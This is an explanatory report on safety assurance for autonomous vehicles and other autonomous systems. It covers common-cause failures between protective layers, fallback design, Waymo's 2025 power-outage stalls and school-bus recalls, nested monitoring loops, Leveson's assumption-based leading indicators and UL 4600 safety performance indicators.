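| State oversight | An assessment of the company's safety plans | Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for such tests |

Each weakness might have been tolerable if the next layer had been strong, but Uber had weakened several layers at once, and they relied on each other to make up for their limits. Suppressing braking is less dangerous with two attentive operators, and a single inattentive operator is less dangerous if the car can brake by itself.

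### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose a car has two protective layers, and each fails once in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in 10,000 emergencies. But part of each layer's failures may come from a common cause, such as a shared sensor or darkness that affects both the software and the operator. If β is that part and p is each layer's failure rate, the chance that both fail is

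βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers common causes, which disable both layers at once. The second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 1% and β = 10%, the result is

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

or about once in 1,000, nearly eleven times as often as with independent failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | Once in 10,000 emergencies |
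| 1% | About once in 5,000 |
| 10% | About once in 900 |
| 100% | Once in 100 |

Adding a third layer that is vulnerable to the same cause hardly helps. At β = 10%, all three layers would still fail together about once in 1,000 emergencies, because the common cause already accounts for almost all the joint failures. Removing that cause would help far more.

A disabled layer has a failure rate of 100%. If Uber's software failed in one of every 100 emergencies, the Volvo's automatic braking was disabled, and the operator looked away a third of the time, all three layers would fail together in one of every 300 emergencies. Assuming a 1% failure rate for each layer would instead give a combined rate of one in a million.

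The Cruise crash shows how one bad input can defeat several protections. The software failed to track the pedestrian accurately, so it misidentified the side of impact and chose the wrong fallback. It also had no reliable track that could have revealed her under the moving car. Tesla's detector may have a similar weakness if it uses the same cameras as the driving software.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, treat independence and diversity as design principles alongside layering. Aviation practice allows developers to meet less demanding assurance requirements for one of two channels only if they can show that the channels are sufficiently independent. Fenn and colleagues also point out that in the simplest backup design, the main function has to detect its own failure and hand over to the backup. This is hard for a learned component,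 which may produce a wrong answer without any sign of error.

### Designing a fallback for unfamiliar conditions

Most fallbacks have to work when the machine's normal assumptions have already failed. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers should prepare for this. It requires a separate argument in the safety case for operation outside the intended context.

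Developers first describe the conditions the machine might encounter outside its operational design domain and work out what could become dangerous there. For example, a drone may lose contact with its base in a storm and drift out to sea, where landing, its usual safety response, could destroy it.

The machine also has to recognise when it is leaving its domain. To decide that the rain is too heavy, it may have to use an indirect signal, such as automatic windscreen wipers switching to high speed. Since sensors are imprecise and slow, Hawkins and colleagues recommend setting stricter limits than the real ones. A drone designed for winds up to 15 km/h might use 12 km/h as its limit. To prevent it from switching rapidly between "inside" and "outside" states near that value, developers can make it stay in the "outside" state for a minimum time.

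Next, developers examine every change between automated and human control, inside and outside the domain. On a ship that can navigate by itself only in wide channels, automation could continue too long as the channel narrows. It could also hand over control in open water when the crew is not ready. The ship should never start automated operation outside its domain, so the guidance treats this as an error in detection or processing.

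Developers then define what the guidance calls a minimum risk strategy and verify that the machine follows it. The strategy may involve several actions. For example, a satellite that loses contact with the ground may turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the Earth and listen for commands. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise back into its permitted range, but a car in extreme weather cannot change the weather, so it needs a different strategy.

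The system can also hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost a kilometre in that time. The person may also misunderstand what the machine is doing and override a safe action. Handovers tend to happen in difficult situations, and because they are rare, people get little practice at them.

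### When stopping is dangerous

Arizona's 2018 rules for driverless cars, which the NTSB quotes, give a complete stop as their example of a minimal risk condition. Stopping is often the best choice, and in San Francisco it would have spared the pedestrian the dragging. But it depends on assumptions just as pulling over does:

| Fallback | What has to be true | When it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
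| Stop immediately | The machine can safely remain where it is | On a railway crossing, in rising floodwater, or in front of a lorry that cannot brake in time |
| Pull over | The path and the space under the car are clear | After hitting a person |
| Return to the intended domain | There is a safe way back | When floodwater blocks the road behind |
| Hand over to a person | The person is ready and understands the situation | When the operator is distracted or has only a second to react |
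| Land | The ground below is suitable | Over water or a crowd |

The table suggests that developers should monitor the assumptions behind a fallback as well as those behind normal driving. Before pulling over, a car needs current evidence that its path is clear, and it should keep checking while it moves. Unexpected resistance at the wheels after a collision should make the car stop. Developers also need to decide in advance which available fallback is least harmful when none clearly meets its conditions.

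That choice also affects who is put at risk. Stopping in a lane exposes the passengers and the traffic behind, while pulling over may endanger someone on the ground. Hawkins and colleagues note that the engineers who judge whether a risk is acceptable are usually not the people who bear it, and they ask developers to document the basis for the decision. They also acknowledge that developers can analyse conditions outside the domain only if they can imagine them.

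## Remote staff and regulators as outer layers: Waymo's robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

A robotaxi that cannot resolve a situation can stop and ask a person for advice, but this fallback depends on a quick answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point that day, and some of them waited at junctions for answers that came late.

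### The power cut in San Francisco

Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that Saturday, but Waymo does not say how many crossings involved a request.

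The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) answers to the California Public Utilities Commission with the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail, and the cars cope without notable problems |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
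| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| After 17:14 | A stationary Waymo car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of problems with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this confuses stops with cars. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so nobody outside the company knows how many unanswered requests caused. The car at the substation was in the way almost three hours before the surge, so the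 backlog does not explain that case.

The backlog also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests. There had been a warning six months before the backlog, when dispatchers called the hotline five times on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor.

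### Ten staff and sixty requests a minute

A small example shows how quickly such a backlog grows. Suppose 10 remote staff each need 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer

10 × (60 / 30) = 20 requests a minute

On a normal day, an average of 5 requests arrive each minute, so the staff are busy a quarter of the time. Ten people seem to be more than enough if cars run into difficulties independently of each other. The number of requests per minute then follows a Poisson distribution, and it would exceed 20, the most the staff can handle, only about once in 23 years.

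In a power cut, the cars' difficulties have a common cause. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute:

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests received | Requests answered | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 200 | 400 | 20 minutes |

If requests then fall back to 5 a minute, the staff need another 27 minutes to clear the queue. The city's reports also peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, which fits this pattern. In reality the queue would level off, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be standing still. Stationary robotaxis can also block each other. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, staff may then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult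 if they deal with each car in isolation.

Waymo has not published its staffing calculations. According to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be more than enough when the cars' problems are independent, but far too few when one event causes problems for many cars at once.

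To keep up with 60 requests a minute, the company in the example would need 30 staff, who would be busy only 8% of the time on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper, and Waymo chose to do that. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and a product director quoted by Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, said that cars there don't need to contact remote staff about traffic lights that are out. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests. Letting cars skip these requests removes a human check just when many traffic lights are out, so it is safe only if the cars rarely needed the answer.

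### How the cars came to pass stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down for such buses in autumn 2025, but some then drove on too early. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software was designed to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and the release changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the school bus's way, and the car moved on to clear the road. Moving makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out, but traffic must stay put when a school bus has its stop arm extended.

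Several people and organisations noticed the problem separately. Waymo found its first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded others. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October after a media report about a bus in Atlanta. Waymo was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

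The August release may not explain all of the illegal passes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine between May 2025 and January 2026. Any before the new software was on the road must have had another cause.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it also wrote to reassure the Austin school district about software updates. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer, who counted five more violations after that letter. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the update.

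The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo, in an e-mail titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to the district's spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

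### A wrong answer from a remote agent

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best-documented one, which occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

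The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the person supervising it gave it the wrong information. A car that had waited for the stop arms to retract, without help, would have done better. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo completed the update.

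The update may still have helped. The affected software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year had passed since then. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following twelve, most would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had dropped from 10 to 2.5. The public cannot check whether the rate fell because, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the total is hidden. The same website reports that Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March. That is weak evidence of safe behaviour, since a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened on 22 September. Even a much lower rate would mean that the update had not removed every cause.

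### How long each loop took

| Who or what | How the problem came to light | Decision | Action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Sensors detected the bus | The car is in the way | The car drove on | Seconds |
| Remote agent, 12 January | A question from the car | "No" | The car drove on | Less than one bus stop |
| Waymo's engineers and field safety committee | Monitoring, first known case on 22 September | Urgent update, 30 October | All cars updated by 17 November | 56 days |
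| Waymo's safety board | Review of the same behaviour | Recall, 2 December | Filed on 10 December | 79 days |
| NHTSA | A media report from Atlanta | Evaluation, 17 October 2025 | Recall query, 6 November 2026 | 410 days |
| NTSB | Reports from the Austin school district | Investigation, 23 January 2026 | Report with recommendations, not yet published | 12 to 14 months expected |

The times for Waymo and NHTSA are measured from 22 September 2025. NHTSA started 13 days before Waymo decided on the update. Checking the remedy was the slowest step, with 354 days between the end of the update and the recall query. The school district had some of the best evidence but no authority over the cars.

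During the power cut, Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes after requests surged. That is fast for a company, but in the queue example 400 cars would be waiting after 10 minutes.

### Three nested loops

Burton and McDermid describe loops like these as nested, with each outer loop checking the results of the ones inside it:

1. Dynamic safety management takes place in and around the vehicle. A monitoring component or a human operator observes the car and its surroundings and changes what the car does.
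2. Continuous assurance is the company's task. It uses evidence from operation to look for flaws in the safety case itself, and responds with new tests, software changes, different procedures or a smaller operational design domain.
3. Continuous regulation compares predicted with actual risk. Regulators may then have to change their own rules as well as act against a company.

Any change in the first loop should lead to a review in the second. In the August release, for example, a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions made an older rule about buses unsafe.

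Burton and McDermid want the people in charge of each loop to decide what to observe, how to tell a real deviation from a temporary fluctuation, and how to choose a response. They suggest watching how often human operators intervene, since a rise may mean that the operating conditions have changed. Waymo's new alert does this for unlit traffic lights. Burton and McDermid also admit that such early signs sometimes become apparent only after an incident, as happened with Waymo.

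#### A supervisor with a different model

Burton and McDermid's argument that a supervising layer needs a fundamentally different model of the world applies to people as well as software. Each car in San Francisco dealt with the junction in front of it, but a count of requests to remote staff across the fleet can reveal a power cut that no single car could identify. The cameras on Austin's school buses are even more independent of the driving software, because they record any vehicle that passes an extended stop arm, whatever the reason.

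A remote agent should also qualify, since people know why traffic stops for school buses. But on 12 January the agent was asked only whether the signals were active, which required little of that knowledge. Burton and McDermid say effective human control requires enough time, an understanding of the consequences and information from outside the system. They also warn that people tend to approve a system's suggestion without properly checking it. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see or how long the answer took, so it is unclear which of their conditions was missing.

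Burton and McDermid acknowledge that such a model is hard to find and that the supervisor must also choose the right response. One reason is the "semantic gap" between what people want a system to do and what engineers manage to specify. They think machine learning is a promising way to build supervising models, but leave this to future research. Waymo's alert still depends on engineers foreseeing the problem, because it counts requests about unlit traffic lights and may miss a surge caused by flooded streets.

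#### Recalls that restrict where the cars drive

The second loop worked differently in two later recalls. In one, NHTSA says a defect could make Waymo's cars slow down but then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. According to the recall report, which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo made interim changes to its operations on 20 April 2026, eleven days before it reported the defect. In the other recall, NHTSA says 3,871 vehicles could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software.

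In both cases the company first reduced the cars' exposure and left the permanent repair for later. With the school buses, however, it kept driving during school hours and relied on the update. If it had paused then, it would have lost rides every weekday, but it would also have protected the children from failures whose causes the engineers had not yet found, including a remote agent's mistake.

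### What companies have to report

The recall and crash rules that applied to Waymo did not by themselves bring either problem to light quickly:

| Rule | What it requires | Limits in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 | Reports of crashes | No school-bus incident involved a collision |
| US recall rules, 49 CFR Part 573 | A report on a safety defect, its history and the remedy | The company usually has to decide first that there is a defect |
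| California's decision D.24-11-002 | Reports of stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help | San Francisco cannot see the detailed reports |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In-service reporting as a condition of type approval for fully automated vehicles | It does not apply in the United States |

The crash-reporting order can get information to NHTSA quickly. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. For the school bus incidents, NHTSA had to request information case by case.

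California's rule comes closest to measuring what went wrong in the power cut, but Waymo claims that its quarterly data on stops is confidential, and it released the December totals voluntarily. The company argues that the number of stops does not show how they affected traffic, and that only an expert review of each stop can show whether the car needed help. San Francisco replies that city staff and the company could do this review together, and that the city needs the locations and durations of stops to plan for an earthquake.

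The city also wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues to address in the current rulemaking. The city has the stronger case, because its request doesn't depend on how many of the December delays were Waymo's fault.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who said the power cut showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff and then asked NHTSA to investigate.

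Counting accidents is too slow for the regulator's loop. Burton and McDermid mention a target of one hazardous event in 10 million hours of driving. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, which is roughly 200,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 mph. At exactly the target rate, they would have one such event about every 50 weeks on average. Showing with 95% confidence that they meet the target would take almost three years of driving without any such event, and the software would have changed many times by then. Burton and McDermid therefore suggest that regulators also collect figures that can change sooner, such as how often people have to intervene and how often a company updates its software or has to revise its safety case.

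## Deriving leading indicators from assumptions: Leveson's method and UL 4600

A company or regulator can easily count interventions and software updates, but can't tell from a rising count which part of the safety case is failing. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the search for leading indicators should start from the assumptions on which engineers based a particular system's safety. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that such an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak.

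### Why a maintenance backlog predicts so little

The chemical industry has long looked for a few indicators that work at any plant, such as the amount of overdue maintenance, the number of small leaks, or staff attitudes to safety. Leveson says decades of this work have brought little progress, and suspects that effective general indicators may not exist.

In a maintenance backlog, a dripping tap and a dead pressure gauge each count as one overdue job. The backlog also shrinks if managers schedule less maintenance. Union Carbide had severely cut maintenance procedures to save money at its plant in Bhopal, India, before a toxic gas release there in 1984 caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history. A short backlog at that plant could have meant that few jobs had been scheduled.

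The more informative signs were specific to the plant. Its safety depended on a refrigeration unit that kept the stored chemical cool. When staff turned the unit off, they also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, so it could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years before the accident had found leaking valves, bad gauges and inoperable alarms, but Union Carbide didn't make sure they were fixed. Leveson therefore wants every indicator to come with a planned action and a person responsible for it, because managers tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their other goals.

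Khawaji's thesis *Developing System-Based Leading Indicators for Proactive Risk Management* (2012), which Leveson supervised, criticises the industry's guidelines for treating each indicator as an independent measure, such as the failure of one barrier. This misses how barriers depend on each other. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. NASA's Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia, and Leveson says that none of them helped to predict the loss.

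Leveson's own evidence comes mainly from accidents, though, and hindsight makes the important signs easy to pick out. Measuring how well a broken gauge predicts an accident would also require counting the plants that had broken gauges and no accident.

### From controllers to assumptions

Leveson's method uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that covers inadequate control as well as broken parts. A handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work and increased engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards into a motorway embankment. The protection against using reverse thrust in the air worked as designed, but it relied on the assumption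 that an aircraft on the ground always presses firmly on its wheels.

The full method has seven steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers as a hierarchy, from software and operators up to managers and regulators, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A necessary command may be missing, a command may be wrong for the situation or badly timed, or it may last too long or stop too soon.
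4. Work out how each of these could happen, and design safeguards.
5. Write down what has to be true for each safeguard to work.
6. Judge whether each assumption is vulnerable, meaning that it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime.
7. For each vulnerable assumption, specify how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds.

The sixth step replaces the usual probability estimate, which Leveson distrusts for new technology. For the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, the assumed rate of dangerous malfunctions was one per 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

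Leveson classifies events only as possible or impossible. This keeps engineers from dismissing a hazard with an invented number, but almost anything is possible, so the list of possible events can become very long. She treats some events as impossible for practical purposes, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, and concedes that plausibility is partly a substitute for likelihood. The severity of the hazard then determines which assumptions matter most.

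Leveson distinguishes three ways of dealing with a vulnerable assumption. Suppose a pressure tank is safe only if its inside stays dry, because moisture would corrode the metal until the tank burst. Putting a drying agent in the tank is a shaping action, which helps keep the assumption true. Installing a device that shuts the plant down when the tank starts to leak is a hedging action, which prepares for the assumption's failure. A plan to store a different gas in the tank is a signpost, an event that should prompt engineers to check the assumption again and perhaps change the safeguards.

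Leveson and Thomas describe what can happen without signposts. In the 1970s, a chemical company judged a catalyst inert. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two explosions at the company's plants involved the catalyst. Engineers designing a new plant still assumed it was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too. A rule requiring a new test after any change to the catalyst would have been a signpost, and the first explosion should have triggered a review even without such a rule.

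### A worked example: the traffic collision system in airliners

Leveson's main example is the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It reads transponder signals from nearby aircraft and can issue traffic advisories, which show the pilot where another aircraft is, and resolution advisories, which tell the pilot to change height to avoid it. Three controllers can influence how the pilot responds: TCAS, the air traffic controller, and the airline, which writes the procedures and trains the crew.

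The table follows one safeguard through the whole method. The hazard, unsafe control action, safeguard, assumption and use of training come from Leveson's analysis. The other entries illustrate how an airline could complete the record.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazard | TCAS contributes to the pilot losing control of the aircraft |
| Unsafe control action | TCAS issues a distracting resolution advisory during take-off |
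| Safeguard | The pilot can select a mode that shows traffic but gives no instructions |
| Assumption | Pilots use this mode only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways |
| Vulnerability | Possible: a pilot may forget to switch back |
| Shaping action | Training, and a checklist item after take-off |
| Hedging action | A reminder in the cockpit if the mode is still on at cruising height |
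| Signpost | An airport introduces new procedures for parallel runways |
| Check | Each month, the airline searches recorded flight data for use of the mode at other times |
| Response | The airline finds out why and changes the training, or asks for a change to the design |

The safeguard also creates a new danger, because an aircraft in this mode gets no instructions to avoid a collision. Engineers therefore have to continue the analysis after adding a safeguard. Leveson and Thomas suggest using flight data that airlines already record for such checks, which would keep the cost down.

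The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows how assumptions can fail higher up in the hierarchy. The designers of TCAS had no practical way to send its advisories to the ground automatically. They therefore decided that a pilot who received conflicting instructions should follow TCAS, while the co-pilot informed the ground by radio. This assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow TCAS and that pilots would do so. Two air traffic controllers were also supposed to be on duty.

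At the Swiss centre handling the two aircraft, the staffing assumption had been false at night for some time. The airline involved had not been training its pilots to follow TCAS in every conflict, and apparently nobody was making sure it did. Nor had anyone checked whether pilots followed TCAS in practice. Maintenance work had also disabled the controller's audible conflict alert, and he did not know.

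Checking the staff rota and the training plan could have revealed two of these failures long before the collision. Such a check shows when a layer of protection is missing, so that someone can restore it. It would not have predicted the collision, since a lone controller had presumably worked many nights without incident.

### A review that takes too long

The method also applies to management. After the Columbia accident, NASA created an Independent Technical Authority that had to approve exceptions to technical requirements, so that pressure to save time or money would not decide the matter. Leveson warns that engineers may start to work around the authority if approvals take too long. She suggests measuring how long approvals take and having someone investigate if the time rises significantly.

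Staff can easily game this measure, because the quickest way to shorten a review is to approve everything. Leveson lists routine approvals as a separate risk, so NASA would need a second measure, such as independently re-examining some approved exceptions. She also suggests assigning monitoring to people outside the project, who have less to gain from a good result.

An early version of Leveson's analysis listed 250 risks for the authority. She says that NASA could handle most of them with shaping and hedging actions rather than continual measurement. One risk was that a series of small decisions would undermine the authority's independence, and Leveson and Thomas report that the US Government Accountability Office later documented such a decline. One confirmed risk is weak evidence for a method that lists hundreds, but it shows that checking the assumption of independence would have been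 worthwhile.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for the safety of autonomous products, links indicators directly to the safety case. Each safety performance indicator has a metric, a threshold and a claim that it tests. Ride comfort, for example, is worth measuring, but it counts as a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that the logic works in only one direction:

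threshold breached ⇒ claim false

threshold not breached ⇏ claim true

A breach of an indicator's threshold matters even if nobody has been hurt, because it can mean that a safety claim is false. A reading within the threshold does little to prove the claim. A faulty sensor or a chance result in a small sample can also cause a breach, so engineers have to investigate before they give up the claim.

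UL 4600 does not allow companies to rely on lagging indicators alone. It strongly recommends that they compare what their leading indicators predicted with the harm that later occurred, and adjust the indicators to match. It also requires them to link the data to the exact version of the product it came from. For Waymo's school bus problem, that would mean recording which software version each car was running when it passed a bus.

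Under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means in it, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A company can therefore choose an easy claim or a generous threshold, or loosen the threshold after a breach, much as the staff at Bhopal did with their alarm. An outside reviewer needs to see every change to a threshold and the reason for it.

### Three indicators for detecting pedestrians

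Koopman (2021) uses the claim that a car avoids pedestrians to show how a safety case is built up. It rests on smaller claims: the car detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it can't. Suppose the first of these says that the car detects every visible pedestrian early enough to stop. At 10 m/s, with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², it needs

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 15 m

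The company could test this claim with three indicators. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Where | Metric | Breach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle | Distance to a pedestrian when tracking begins, minus the stopping distance | Below 0 m, unless something had hidden the pedestrian | Pedestrians the car never detects |
| Across the fleet | Share of visible pedestrians that cars detected late or not at all, according to people who review a sample of recordings | More than 1 in 10,000 | Situations missing from the sample |
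| In the engineering process | Number of releases that changed the detector without a full repeat of the pedestrian tests | More than 0 | Kinds of pedestrian missing from the tests |

The first metric needs a careful definition of when tracking begins. In the Tempe crash, Uber's car first detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away. At about 20 m/s, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 50 metres, so an indicator based on first detection would have shown a margin of 57 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, which prevented it from predicting that she would cross. The indicator should instead use the distance at which the car first has both a stable track and a plausible prediction.

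False alarms need their own indicator because a detector can miss very few pedestrians by reporting them everywhere. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that a draft of UL 4600 required evidence for perception claims to include at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects.

The fleet threshold is harder to justify. In principle, the company can calculate it from the risk it is prepared to accept:

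highest rate of late detections = acceptable collision rate / share of late detections that end in a collision

If the company accepts one collision in 10 million encounters with pedestrians, and one late detection in 1,000 ends in a collision, the threshold is one late detection in 10,000 encounters. If one late detection in 100 actually ends in a collision, the same threshold allows ten times as many collisions. Before deployment, the company can only estimate the share of late detections that end in a collision, and this share may differ between a quiet suburb and a city centre.

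### Deriving monitors from the safety argument

A safety case for a driverless car contains too many claims for engineers to choose indicators by instinct. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose going through the finished argument and asking what could defeat each part of it during operation. They write each answer as a challenge claim and identify the counter-evidence that would support it. Engineers then decide what to monitor, how to judge the result, and what reading triggers a response.

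Their example is an object detector in a driverless car:

| Part of the safety argument | Challenge during operation | Counter-evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | Its performance on the road falls short | Missed detections across the fleet in a set period |
| The test cases cover the operating context | The cars encounter different conditions | Observations of the actual conditions |
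| The test platform represents the real vehicle | Someone has changed the vehicle since the tests | Reports of changes to the vehicle |

The last row needs no sensor, because an administrative procedure can supply the evidence. A new bumper or camera mount can invalidate old test results without causing immediate errors, so this check can catch the change before the car's performance gets worse. The method also lets a reviewer identify any claim that has no monitor.

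It cannot do this for an assumption that nobody wrote into the argument. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why such omissions are likely. A robot that swerves to avoid a person relies on many implicit assumptions about how people move and what its sensors can detect. In one example, an infrared camera can find workers only if it detects their body heat through their clothes. If the safety case doesn't mention clothing, nobody will monitor this assumption, and the camera may miss a worker in a thick insulated jacket.

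Adler and Klaes recommend that developers also explain why they believe their list of assumptions is complete, so that an auditor can question it. STPA may help developers add to the list. Leveson and Thomas say that in many comparisons it found every scenario that older methods found, and more. They developed STPA, so they have an interest in that result, and the comparisons don't show that it finds every possible scenario.

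### Monitoring the indicators themselves

Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, looked at the reasoning behind safety performance indicators as a whole. Their argument pattern starts from the claim that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three further claims support it:

1. The company has defined enough indicators, including leading ones that give it time to act.
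2. It collects breaches reliably, analyses them promptly and finds their causes.
3. It responds adequately, by correcting the safety case, changing the product or restricting its use. Restrictions can range from a lower speed to grounding the fleet.

They then attack their own argument with eleven challenge claims. One is that no set of indicators can be sufficient for a complex system in an open world. Another is that a response may come too late even if the indicator works. To find out whether such challenges are true of a particular product, they propose eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor the performance of the other indicators. These are four of them:

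| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs, but no lower-level indicator gave a warning | The indicators do not cover the danger |
| The same breach recurs before engineers have analysed the last one | The safety team is overloaded |
| Nobody can find the cause of a breach | The system does not record enough information |
| Breaches continue after the response | The response did not work |

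The last one fits Waymo's school bus problem. An indicator tied only to the software fault might have missed the illegal pass that followed a remote agent's wrong answer. A count of all illegal passes after the update, whatever their cause, would have included it and shown that the remedy was incomplete.

Ratiu and colleagues call their work an initial step and have not yet validated the meta-SPIs. The pattern can help a reviewer find weaknesses in a company's plan, but following it does not show that the company's indicators work.

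### Counting surprises

The first meta-SPI in the table counts a kind of surprise. In Koopman's view, developers must expect surprises and use feedback from the field to handle them. UL 4600 ties this feedback to the safety case. A company can count every event that its hazard analysis did not include, even if the car coped with it. If new kinds of event keep appearing, that suggests more remain to be found, although no single count shows what the engineers have missed.

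A statistical estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good makes this more precise:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events so far

Suppose a fleet has made 200 unexpected stops, and engineers have sorted them by cause. If 12 causes have each occurred only once, the chance that the next stop has a new cause is about 6%. If only two causes have each occurred once, the chance is about 1%.

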